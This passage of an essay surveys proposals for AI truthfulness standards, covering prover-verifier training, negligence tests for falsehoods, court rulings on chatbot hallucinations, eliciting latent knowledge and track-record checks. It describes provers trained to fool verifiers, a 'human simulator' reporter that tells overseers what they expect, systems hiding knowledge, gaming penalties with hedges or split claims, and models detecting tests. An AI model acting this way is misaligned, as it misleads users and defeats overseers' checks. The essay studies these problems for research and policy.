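The helpful prover did better on this measure. Raters judged its solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds, and by the end they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the prover had become much better at maths. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained for correctness alone.

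This is encouraging evidence that training against a weak program can help people, but it comes from one set of fairly easy problems. In each round, the researchers also left out about a third of the problems because they had only correct or only incorrect solutions for them. The evidence that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten raters judged the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results. The method was also sensitive to the difference in size between the models. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

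#### Reducing the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite its working as a legible argument. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver for correctness, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover they trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%.

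Kim and Lee have not shown that this avoids the tax altogether, because they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. A translator has to keep the solver's wrong answers too, so the scheme still depends on a verifier that can reject them.

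Researchers have not settled on a definition of legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that some define it by whether a weak verifier can catch bad answers, and others by whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. Reasoning can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a reader may follow each line of an argument even though it skips a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in.

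Others use the exchange between prover and verifier without training either model for it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model questions another about its answer to an expert-level question, and the outcome determines whether the answer is reported or withheld. Zhang and colleagues simulated this method on two sets of difficult questions. For some pairs of models, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for others they were not.

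### Truth and credibility

Joe Collman, a critic of the proposals in *Truthful AI*, objects that a rule requiring truth will enforce credibility instead, since evaluators can only require that a system's claims pass their checks. Developers will meet such a rule most efficiently by optimising for credibility, so their systems may become better at passing the checks without becoming more truthful.

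An experiment by Kirchner and colleagues shows how this can happen. They rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, by which point it was earning its reward mostly with wrong answers. Training the verifier on examples from these runs generally delayed the collapse in accuracy, and some verifiers eventually lasted a whole run without it. But this training required the correct answers, so it is not an available remedy where nobody has them. The pilot that tested the sneaky solutions on people also included solutions from this experiment. It found no significant improvement in how well the raters judged them, though the same doubts about learning and fatigue apply.

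Collman thinks even a reliable check on explicit claims would not be enough. A system that cannot get away with false statements might instead mislead people with a story or a careful selection of facts. He compares this to forbidding a powerful chess program from giving checkmate with its queen, which would only change how a weak player loses. Users who know that a system meets a truthfulness standard may also trust it more, which could make them easier to mislead in ways the standard does not cover. He thinks some research on truthfulness is worthwhile, but expects that introducing standards like those in *Truthful AI* in the near term would do more harm than good.

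Evans and colleagues partly answer the worry about selective facts by suggesting that users could ask the system whether more research would change their minds. A user could also ask whether a story has just misled her, which would force the system to make an explicit claim. Collman replies that a system cannot reliably avoid misleading a user it knows little about, while one that knows her well could deceive her only when she is unlikely to ask. He accepts that specialists might use such questions to test systems before release, and that catching only a few false answers could be enough if the penalties were high.

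A defender of the feasible standard can use Collman's distinction to argue that enforcing an idealised standard also requires checks and so also rewards credibility, while under a feasible standard users at least know which checks they are relying on. Collman prefers the label "credible AI", mainly because he finds it clearer for thinking about the problem. He thinks it would probably also reduce misplaced trust, but he regards this as an empirical question. He also wants users to see the worst manipulation that can get past a standard, ideally through harmless first-hand experience.

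She can add that some checks are much harder to exploit than others. If the organiser picks the sessions to check at random after the AI system has committed to its schedule, the system cannot arrange the clashes to avoid the checks. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often it would pass a false claim, whatever the system does. Optimising for credibility is much less dangerous when the checks have such a limit.

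However, few everyday claims come with such a limit, and no check on individual claims will stop a system from misleading people with true ones. Collman's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat "passed" as "true", and not to train systems on weak checks alone. His prediction of net harm is harder to assess. It depends on whether the harm from extra trust outweighs the benefit of fewer false claims, and he does not estimate either.

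### Whose checks count

A feasible standard also varies with the user. In Zhang and colleagues' model, how reliably a person carries out a check depends on her effort, her expertise and how demanding the check is, while fatigue limits how many checks she can make. Multiplying the chance that the AI system responds adequately by the chance that she makes no mistake for each check, and then multiplying the results across all the checks, gives a lower bound on the chance that she accepts a true claim.

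Suppose the system always responds adequately and a review consists of five checks. A reviewer who carries out each check correctly 99% of the time will accept a true claim with a probability of at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For a reviewer who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, this minimum falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the standard requires reviewers to accept at least 90% of true claims, the first reviewer meets it, but the second may not.

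It may seem odd for a claim's standing to depend on who reads it. A chatbot with a million users would appear to need a million standards, and a developer who wrote for the least expert users might have to leave out much that others would find useful.

The standard becomes less subjective if it specifies who does the checking, as outcome indistinguishability does with its class of auditors. For example, it is a matter of fact whether a claim about two medicines passes every check that a qualified pharmacist could make in an hour, and the answer is the same for a patient as for a pharmacist. The patient can use that answer even though she could not have made the checks herself.

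Somebody still has to choose the class, and developers have an interest in a weak one. Carr's point that "can" is flexible applies here, since the pharmacist could catch more errors with a day to check, or with access to unpublished trials. The choice can at least depend on the stakes, with expert checks for medicines and the user's own checks for a restaurant recommendation. The class also has to change as better checks become available. Once hospitals have the blood test, auditors who use it belong in the class, and a program that predicts "70%" for everyone should no longer pass.

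## Standards that penalise only avoidable falsehoods

Until somebody invents the blood test, the developer of a program that predicts "70%" for every patient can hardly do better. Evans and colleagues would not penalise this developer, because they want to penalise only "negligent falsehoods". Their definition of the term draws on both standards. Evaluators with ample resources and hindsight first decide whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false. They then ask whether the AI technology of the time could have recognised this from the information available.

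The definition refers to likely falsehoods because evaluators will not always know whether a statement is false. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the context and on how confidently the system spoke. A chatbot that flatly tells a patient that two medicines are safe together should fail if the evidence makes this only 60% likely, even though the statement is probably true.

Evaluators would ignore why the system made the statement. Evans and colleagues worry most about AI "lies", meaning falsehoods selected because they benefit the speaker. It is hard to prove that a system selected a falsehood for that reason, but a rule against every falsehood it could have recognised covers lies without requiring that proof.

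### From a statement to a verdict

Evaluators must first decide what a statement means. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each interpretation for accuracy and weighting the scores by how likely listeners are to interpret the statement that way. If 90% of listeners would think of height, the statement scores about 0.9 out of 1. Because the interpretation can decide the verdict, they see advantages in having some people interpret statements and others judge them.

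If the ground truth process finds that the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, evaluators then ask whether the system was negligent. Later discoveries no longer count against it at this stage. Evaluators consider only the information the system could easily have accessed and anything its developer or owner should reasonably have given it. A hat company that hides its laboratory results from its sales chatbot would therefore be as responsible for the chatbot's false claims as if the company had shared them with the chatbot.

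Evaluators would also ask whether contemporary AI systems in general, rather than this particular system, could have recognised the falsehood. Otherwise companies could escape penalties by deploying systems that are weak or merely seem weak.

One way to test whether a falsehood was avoidable is to compare the system with others built for similar purposes. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an AI system that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. Evaluators put other sales systems in as similar a situation as possible and ask them about the hats. If almost all of them give much more truthful answers, which can include "I don't know", the claim was negligent.

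Evaluators may lack similar systems for comparison when a field is new or a single product dominates it. They could build their own sales system, but doing this for many fields would be expensive. They would also have to decide how much weight their system should give to making sales.

#### Scores and thresholds

The alternative is to give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. For a clear claim, the score is the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as "it will happen around 2pm", the score is something looser, like how close the claim is to the truth. Evaluators train a group of AI systems, the benchmark, to predict the scores that the ground truth process would give. They limit the benchmark's resources so that it reflects what people can fairly expect of AI at the time. A statement is a negligent falsehood if the ground truth score and the benchmark score are both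 below a set threshold.

The scores in this table are invented, with a threshold of 0.4.

| Ground truth score | Benchmark score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Negligent falsehood |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Likely false, but not negligent |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Acceptable |

The claim about the hats might get the scores in the top row if the manufacturer's website listed the test results. It might get the scores in the middle row if the only available evidence was a certificate that looked sound but was wrong. In the bottom row, the benchmark gave the claim a low score, but a later laboratory test supported it. Hindsight can therefore spare a developer a penalty, but it can justify one only if the benchmark also gave the claim a low score.

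The rule needs an exception for probabilities. Suppose a system gives a hat a 50% chance of fading within a year, while the benchmark gives 90% and the ground truth process gives 10%. Both might score the system's claim as inaccurate, which would make the claim negligent even though it is closer to the ground truth than the benchmark's estimate. Evans and colleagues therefore say that a probability between the benchmark's and the ground truth's should not count as negligent.

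A benchmark can serve many fields because its purpose is only to score statements, not to sell a product. However, evaluators may find it easier to judge which of two statements is more accurate than to score single statements consistently.

### When to pay for a full investigation

Evaluators could not afford to investigate every suspicious statement fully, so they would use the tiers described earlier. Evans and colleagues suggest a full investigation when the cheap software's prediction is very uncertain, or perhaps when someone, such as the company that deployed the system, will pay the full cost.

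Suppose users complain about 1,000 statements, and the software is at least 95% confident of its verdict on 900 of them. If that confidence is justified, investigators would be expected to disagree with at most 45 of those 900 verdicts, and only the other 100 complaints need an investigation. A company that believes its case is among the 45 can pay for an investigation. Most users with a small complaint cannot, so evaluators might need to refund people whose appeals succeed.

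Cheap checking software also bears on whether a developer was negligent. If a public program can flag a statement within seconds, using only information available when the system made it, the developer could have run the same program before the system answered.

Evans and colleagues expect such a scheme to take less work in the long run than leaving people to verify what AI systems tell them. Evaluators would have a lot of work to do at the start, but users could then rely on most statements without checking them. If users have to verify every important statement themselves, the total work grows with the number of statements.

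### Why the standard would rise

Under either test of negligence, the standard becomes stricter as evaluators update their benchmark systems. Take the claim with a ground truth score of 0.2 and a benchmark score of 0.7. A newer benchmark might compare the certificate with public test records and give the claim 0.3. The original statement would still not be negligent, because evaluators judge it by the technology of its time, but a system that repeated it now would be negligent. Evaluators could also make the standard stricter by raising the threshold.

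Evans and colleagues want the standard to rise because they expect AI systems to get better at following rules and at misleading people without breaking them. Society could start leniently, while AI falsehoods are easy to detect and usually do little harm. Evans and colleagues also want compliance costs to stay low enough that the rules do not usually prevent ordinary uses of AI.

They make an exception where false statements could do great harm. There, they would consider requiring a minimum level of truthfulness even if no current system can meet it and people have to manage without AI for now. This would still penalise only avoidable falsehoods, because a developer can keep its system out of, say, a neonatal ward.

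The same reasoning applies to single answers. Calling a falsehood "unavoidable" has to mean that the system had good reason for the confidence it expressed, because a system that can say "I don't know" can literally avoid almost any falsehood.

### Errors that every system shares

Comparing systems does not work if they all make the same mistake. For example, every sales system in the hat trade might exaggerate because developers reward them for sales. To address this, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators build their own system for comparison, since it need not be rewarded for sales.

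That helps less when the error comes from shared training data. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. An evaluator's system trained on the same web pages might repeat them too. Evans and colleagues want the benchmark to cover a wide variety of methods, including the best available for producing truthful answers, which should make shared errors less common.

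If the ground truth process gets the answer right, a shared error should not last long. Evaluators would see that the claim scored, say, 0.05 on ground truth and 0.8 on the benchmark, and could use it to train the next benchmark. Developers would not be penalised in the meantime, which seems fair if the technology of the time could not have avoided the error.

The problem is much worse if the evaluators share the error, because a true statement can then get two low scores. Collman worries particularly about false beliefs that almost everyone holds and badly wants to keep. He doubts that a company facing a public outcry would stand by an AI system that had correctly contradicted such a belief. He expects companies and standards committees to start avoiding very unpopular truths. Evans and colleagues would let systems express unorthodox views tentatively, but systems still could not state an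 unpopular truth with the confidence it deserved.

#### How strong to make the benchmark

Under a weak benchmark, falsehoods that developers could easily have prevented don't count as negligent. Suppose a benchmark without web access assigns a claim a 0.7 probability of being true, but would have assigned it 0.1 after a one-minute search. Whether the claim is negligent then depends on whether evaluators allow the search. Evans and colleagues say that the benchmark should be exactly capable enough to be fair, which states the aim but not how to achieve it.

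As with the choice of auditors, developers have a reason to argue for a weak benchmark, but a very strong one would penalise them for mistakes that only an expensive system could have caught. Evaluators could set the benchmark according to what developers can afford. If a system gives medical advice and a search costs a penny, there seems little reason to leave search out of the benchmark.

#### Falsehoods in instalments

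Collman points out that a system could split a negligent falsehood into claims that are not quite negligent. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and a system makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true. Each claim passes, but the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 34%, so a single statement combining them would fail.

Evans and colleagues would judge each claim separately, though in the context of earlier ones. Collman thinks follow-up questions should expose a single system that uses this trick. He is more worried about three systems each making one of the claims to the same user, because then no system would have said anything negligent.

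### Which falsehoods deserve the largest penalties

Evans and colleagues want penalties to rise sharply for claims that any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. One formula they give for how false a claim is, (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, makes the worst falsehoods count more relative to milder ones when *a* is higher. A claim with an accuracy score of 0.05 counts about one and a half times as much as a claim with a score of 0.35 if *a* is 1, and about three times as much if *a* is 3.

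Collman objects that the most obvious falsehoods are often the least misleading. Few people would believe that the United States has three billion inhabitants, but many might accept 370 million. Suppose a large error carries four times the penalty of a small one but does the same expected harm, because people notice the large one more often. Suppose also that halving the chance of either error doubles the chance of the other.

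Users would be best off if large and small errors were equally common, with perhaps 4 of each in every 10,000 answers. A developer that wanted to minimise its penalties would cut the large errors to 2 and let the small ones rise to 8. Users would then face 10 errors instead of 8, and 25% more harm. Collman does not think this exact case is likely, but he expects that minimising penalties will not generally minimise harm.

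He also points out that if penalties ignore consequences, a trivial mistake costs a company as much as an equally clear falsehood that earns it millions. Fines large enough to deter the profitable falsehood might make most AI products uneconomic.

Evans and colleagues leave harm out because it is expensive to trace and because some victims never learn that a system deceived them. Collman accepts that there may be no simple measure of harm that is good enough. Larger penalties in fields such as medicine would help somewhat, though he considers this approach crude.

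### Hedged claims and professed ignorance

A system can usually escape a penalty by sounding unsure. Evans and colleagues say that lowering the confidence of a statement always makes it less likely to count as a negligent falsehood. They distinguish sounding unsure from giving a probability. A system that claims to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is stating a probability with great confidence, and evaluators could penalise it if they thought the figure too high or too low. An unconfident statement encourages listeners to consult other sources.

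Collman replies that a capable system's professed ignorance is itself evidence. If a system that knows a great deal about a subject says it has "no idea" about one question, users may conclude that the question is harder than it looks or that the experts have fallen into groupthink. Users may also be misled if the system knows that something is probably true but hedges instead of saying so, because those who expect it to speak up will take the hedging as evidence that the thing is false.

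For example, suppose a patient thinks there is a 20% chance that her medicine is dangerous with alcohol. She has learned that when a combination is dangerous, her chatbot gives a warning 95% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 5%. When a combination is safe, it says "I don't know" half the time. If it now says "I don't know", the chance of danger falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2.4%

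She could reasonably feel reassured. If the chatbot had good evidence of danger and did not mention it, it misled her badly without making any claim about the medicine.

Hedges can also lose their literal meaning. If a system's "very low confidence" claims are right 80% of the time, users will learn to treat them as 80% likely. Some may use software that removes the caveats.

Evans and colleagues partly answer this when they discuss privacy. A personal assistant that always refuses to discuss its owner's private life reveals nothing by refusing. Similarly, if the chatbot said "I don't know" equally often about safe and dangerous combinations, the patient's estimate would stay at 20%. Collman agrees that consistency matters but concludes that silence is safe only for systems that stay silent in all similar cases. That leaves systems much less freedom than Evans and colleagues seem to want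 them to have.

Evaluators could also test a system's hedges across many conversations. Evans and colleagues propose checking calibration, for example whether about 80% of the claims a system calls 80% likely turn out to be true. This should expose a system that regularly understates its confidence. But a system can be calibrated on average and still mislead people when it matters. If it gives 90% to each of ten statements, knowing that nine are true and one is false, it is perfectly calibrated but has misled listeners about the false one.

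Neither test shows whether the chatbot was hiding something from this patient. Evans and colleagues call "I don't know" a "self-regarding" statement because it is about the system, not the medicine. They say that unless researchers develop reliable tools for inspecting what a system knows, evaluators can judge such statements only by indirect evidence, which will often be insufficient. The truthfulness standard was meant to avoid questions about what a system believes, but Collman's objection raises them again.

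Collman's objection shows that a hedge which protects a developer from a penalty may not protect the user from a false belief. The gap between these two protections is likely to widen as systems become more capable, because users will have more reason to draw conclusions from their silence. But the objection does not show that evaluators should penalise hedging more heavily. A penalty for "I don't know" would encourage systems to guess, and Collman himself thinks that a ban on every misleading statement would leave systems very little they could say.

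### Reasonable care in court

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is higher than the one people usually face, since laws against falsehoods often require an intention to deceive, harm, or both. Part of their defence is that it is often unclear whether an AI system has intentions, and that whoever deploys it can plausibly deny having told it to lie. They also expect checking to be easier for AI, because companies can record everything a system says, while doing the same to people would require constant surveillance.

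Courts have so far dealt with AI falsehoods by asking whether the developer took reasonable care. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) says was apparently the first lawsuit alleging that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT wrongly told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. The journalist doubted the summary and, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), established within an hour and a half that it was untrue.

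The court rejected Walters's claim on several grounds, including that the journalist had not believed the accusation and that Walters had suffered no damage. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's finding on negligence, which was that Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. The court answered that this would be strict liability rather than negligence, because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.

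A court in China reached a similar result after a chatbot invented a campus of a real university. The chatbot then told the user it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and he sued. Song and Wang date the decision to December 2025, while the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove both fault and actual harm. Song and Wang explain that the developer had met its duty of care by using common industry measures to improve accuracy and by warning users about errors. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the court also feared strict liability could hinder innovation.

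Like Evans and colleagues, both courts declined to punish a developer merely because its system said something false. But the courts examined the developer's precautions, while Evans and colleagues would examine the statement, by having evaluators ask other chatbots of the time about the same lawsuit or university. If almost all of those chatbots had admitted that they could not read the lawsuit, or had listed only real campuses, the false claims would have been negligent even if the developers had been careful in general. Evans and colleagues also think that if an AI system breaks a promise about its own behaviour, the promise should probably count as negligent unless something unexpected prevented the system from keeping it. By that standard, the offer of 100,000 yuan was probably negligent.

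A legal test based on industry practice has the same weakness as a comparison between systems that share an error. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to essentially set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to. He adds that courts may have to decide whether a company should have adopted a newer method that works better than the usual ones. American courts have sometimes required companies to do better than their industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although most owners did not yet supply them.

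The two approaches also treat warnings differently. The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's general warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the think tank AEI argues that this encourages companies to be open about their products' problems. But a warning that applies to every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Evans and colleagues prefer occasional caveats on unusually uncertain statements, and compare constant caveats to terms of service that almost all customers ignore.

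Requiring proof of harm also keeps many falsehoods out of court. If a chatbot gives a million people a wrong opening time and each wastes ten minutes, together they lose about 19 years, but hardly any would find it worth suing. Evans and colleagues would let evaluators penalise the statement without first finding someone it harmed.

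## Judging the system when its claims cannot be checked

A negligence test needs somebody who can eventually work out whether a statement was likely to be true. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, works much faster than a laboratory, but scientists can still test any single prediction by experiment. Evans and colleagues expected AI to understand some subjects better than any human evaluator before it outperformed people at everything, so such checks would stop working one subject at a time.

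Evaluators again face a dilemma over claims they cannot verify. Penalising these claims wastes what the AI system knows, but presuming them correct lets it lie without penalty. Nobody would notice if the number of false claims in every 1,000 of them rose from 50 to 500.

When a claim cannot be checked, evaluators can judge its source instead, as patients do when they rely on a pharmacist's training and record. Evans and colleagues suggest that developers will need training methods that produce truthful systems without a person judging every statement. Evaluators could then verify that a developer had used such a method, or let systems they already trust judge the statements of untrusted ones. They could also examine the internal mechanisms that produce a system's claims. Evans and colleagues compare this to verifying the few axioms of a formal system instead of its infinitely many theorems.

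Certifying a training method requires finding out what the developer actually did, which is itself hard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

Even an auditor who knew everything about a system's training would need to know which training methods make a system truthful. The simplest method is to reward true answers to questions people can check, and hope that the system will also answer truthfully when people can't check. Evans and colleagues thought it very unclear whether this would work.

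### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how human checking could fail. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but the vault's machinery is too complicated for her to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show. The system then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage of a safe diamond looks the same as footage from a tampered camera.

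The owner could install more cameras, but a system that searches through enough plans might find one that defeats them all. Christiano and colleagues would rather use information the predictor already has. The predictor seems to need to represent the tampering in some sense to predict the footage from a camera after tampering. They therefore want to train another component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

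The owner can train the reporter on cases where she is sure of the answer, for example by letting a much weaker AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. But two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while a "human simulator" answers with what a person who saw the footage and the plan would believe.

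| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering too subtle for people to detect | No | Yes |

All the training cases are like the top two rows, so we cannot use them to tell the reporters apart. If the owner mislabels some cases, the human simulator will score better because it copies her mistakes.

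If the owner does the checking, the human simulator meets a feasible standard perfectly, since she would accept every answer it gives. The direct translator is more useful, but it can only report the predictor's conclusions, so an honest report will be wrong if the predictor is wrong. Similarly, Evans and colleagues point out that a lie detector for AI would not catch a system that believed its own false statements.

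Christiano and colleagues look for solutions through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it might fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a later example. A human simulator answers "yes" whenever the footage looks fine, while a direct translator's answers also depend on what the camera misses, so a builder might reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replies that a reporter could vary its answers at random. If a person would think there was a 5% chance of hidden tampering, the reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "no" in 5% of such cases, which would tell the owner nothing new.

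#### What training on behaviour can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise the problem mathematically. They distinguish honesty from truthfulness by defining an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. In their training setup, an evaluator rewards answers that match her own best guess.

If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions will predict her verdicts instead of answering honestly. Even if she makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that treats all equally successful systems alike may produce one that predicts her verdicts.

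One of their examples is a system that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. Later it sees code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The questions "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call this code correct?" had the same answer throughout training, but now their answers differ.

A perfect score on checkable questions therefore cannot guarantee honest answers to the rest. But the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that training may produce a dishonest system, not that it probably will. It also does not cover methods that favour honest systems over equally successful dishonest ones, perhaps by using evidence about their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest exploring such methods. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system is truthful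 exactly when it is honest, so it makes sense to reward true answers where people can recognise them.

They assume that the system and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables. Without this assumption, it may be hard even to say what an honest answer is, because the system might have no concept that corresponds to the one in the question.

#### Progress since 2021

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues offered no solution in June 2026, but researchers have made progress on narrower problems.

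In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. For example, one model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then compared ways of uncovering the secret. The most effective was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, which requires no access to the model's internal workings. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they could tell when a method had succeeded, but there is no known answer to check against for what a model may have learned on its own.

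*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it which level of oversight applies. Once the model is deployed, developers can request the behaviour that would satisfy an "ideal" evaluator. This aims at an idealised standard, although no ideal evaluator takes part in the training. The model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it has seen, and it might extrapolate to one who is only slightly harder to fool than those.

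The evidence is also encouraging for models that have no special reason to hide anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's "belief" about an event from many of its responses, then tests how much of that belief a single question about the event's probability would have revealed. For the best models, the one answer recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses, while for weak models the share was much lower. So what a good model states usually fits how it behaves, but the belief may still be false, and the model might be less frank if training had rewarded it for saying what people expect.

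### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Philosophers of science faced a similar problem with computer simulations. According to Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), the philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity" for it. In Schliesser's paraphrase, a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot follow its steps from input to output in time. Physicists used some opaque simulations because they found the results useful enough.

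Opacity of this kind depends on who is checking and how much time they have. A calculation with a million steps may be opaque to a reviewer with a week but not to a team with ten years. An idealisation that removes limits on time would remove this opacity. Schliesser allows that some processes may be opaque in a way that extra time would not fix.

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek argue that people can gain knowledge from a simulation even if it remains partly opaque. Their view, "computational reliabilism", adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For instance, someone who sees a bus coming can justifiably believe it is coming without knowing how eyes work. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the view to algorithms. Its working definition is that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a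 reliable algorithm produced it.

Nobody can tell from a single output whether an algorithm is reliable, so Durán's computational reliabilism uses "reliability indicators" outside the algorithm, such as formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of the experts involved and the research culture they work in. He contrasts this approach with demanding transparency, using the example of an algorithm that labels suspects as criminal or non-criminal. He argues that transparency would justify believing the label, even if the method behind it is bad, whereas under computational reliabilism the algorithm would count as unreliable.

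The definition works like an idealised standard, because an algorithm's reliability may be hidden from its users. In the earlier example, two patients' chatbots correctly say that two medicines are safe together, and one patient asks a pharmacist while the other simply trusts the chatbot. If the chatbots are reliable, the definition counts both patients as justified, although the second has no idea how often the chatbot is wrong. The indicators make the definition feasible to use, and a defender of feasible standards would want somebody to have checked them before the patient takes the medicine.

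Schliesser also doubts that machines can take over the checking completely. People could build machines to check an AI system's answers, but these would be opaque too, and somebody would have to diagnose and repair them. He compares this to a ruler who cannot observe a whole nation, appoints officials to do it, and then needs inspectors because he cannot observe the officials either. Certifying bodies for AI would have the same problem.

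### What a track record can show

A record of past answers is probably the most direct evidence of reliability. If a system is wrong about a fraction *p* of its claims, and evaluators check *n* of them independently, the chance that they find no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of passing every check is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower still for higher error rates. If a system passes all 300 checks, evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%.

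If a system makes no errors in a set of checks, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of checks. Showing that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 claims takes about 3,000 checks without an error, and showing that it is wrong less than once in a million takes about 3 million. A single error in 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Evans and colleagues think that evaluators would have to automate at least part of this work, since checking thousands of conversations by hand is impractical.

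The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If a chatbot answers 300 questions about medicines from one database, the answers may all be right or wrong together. The developer can also make the system's record look better than it is. If evaluators count falsehoods as a share of all claims, the developer can halve that share by having the system add one obvious truth for every claim it already makes.

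More importantly, the calculation assumes that the unchecked claims resemble the checked ones, but people often can't check a claim because it is harder. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims. People can check 700 of them, of which 1% are false, and can't check the other 300, of which 30% are false. Overall, 97 claims are false, or nearly 10%. Evaluators who sample only from the 700 will never discover this, however many they check. A human simulator would be the extreme case, with a perfect record on everything the evaluators can judge.

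A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Evans and colleagues worry that one could tell the truth to automated testers and lie to people. Developers might arrange this deliberately, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests. Some models can already recognise tests. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human baseline was 0.92.

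Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by sampling claims from real use. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release, with the users' consent. If evaluators draw 300 claims at random from everything the system says and pay for a proper investigation of each, the record will include claims that are expensive to check as well as cheap ones, but not claims that nobody can check.

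Some claims that cannot be checked now can be checked later, as happened with claims about the far side of the moon. A developer could store a system's forecasts and scientific predictions now and score them in ten years. The scores would show how the system did on claims that nobody could check when it made them, which is much closer to what evaluators want to know. But by then the developer will have replaced the system, and the scores will apply only to the old one.

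Evaluators can also test how a system responds to its own mistakes. Evans and colleagues suggest requiring that it never lie to defend an earlier error. When it makes a false claim, evaluators ask related questions and see whether it revises the claim in response to contrary evidence. This could be useful even if they cannot check the original claim, because they may be able to check some of the follow-up answers.

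### Licensing a use instead of opening the model

Even if track records on checkable claims can mislead, Konrad and colleagues argue against requiring developers to explain how a model works inside before anyone relies on it. They accept that such explanations are useful evidence, but call it the "open-box fallacy" to let them decide whether people may deploy a system. They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of what happens in their brains. Hospitals rely instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

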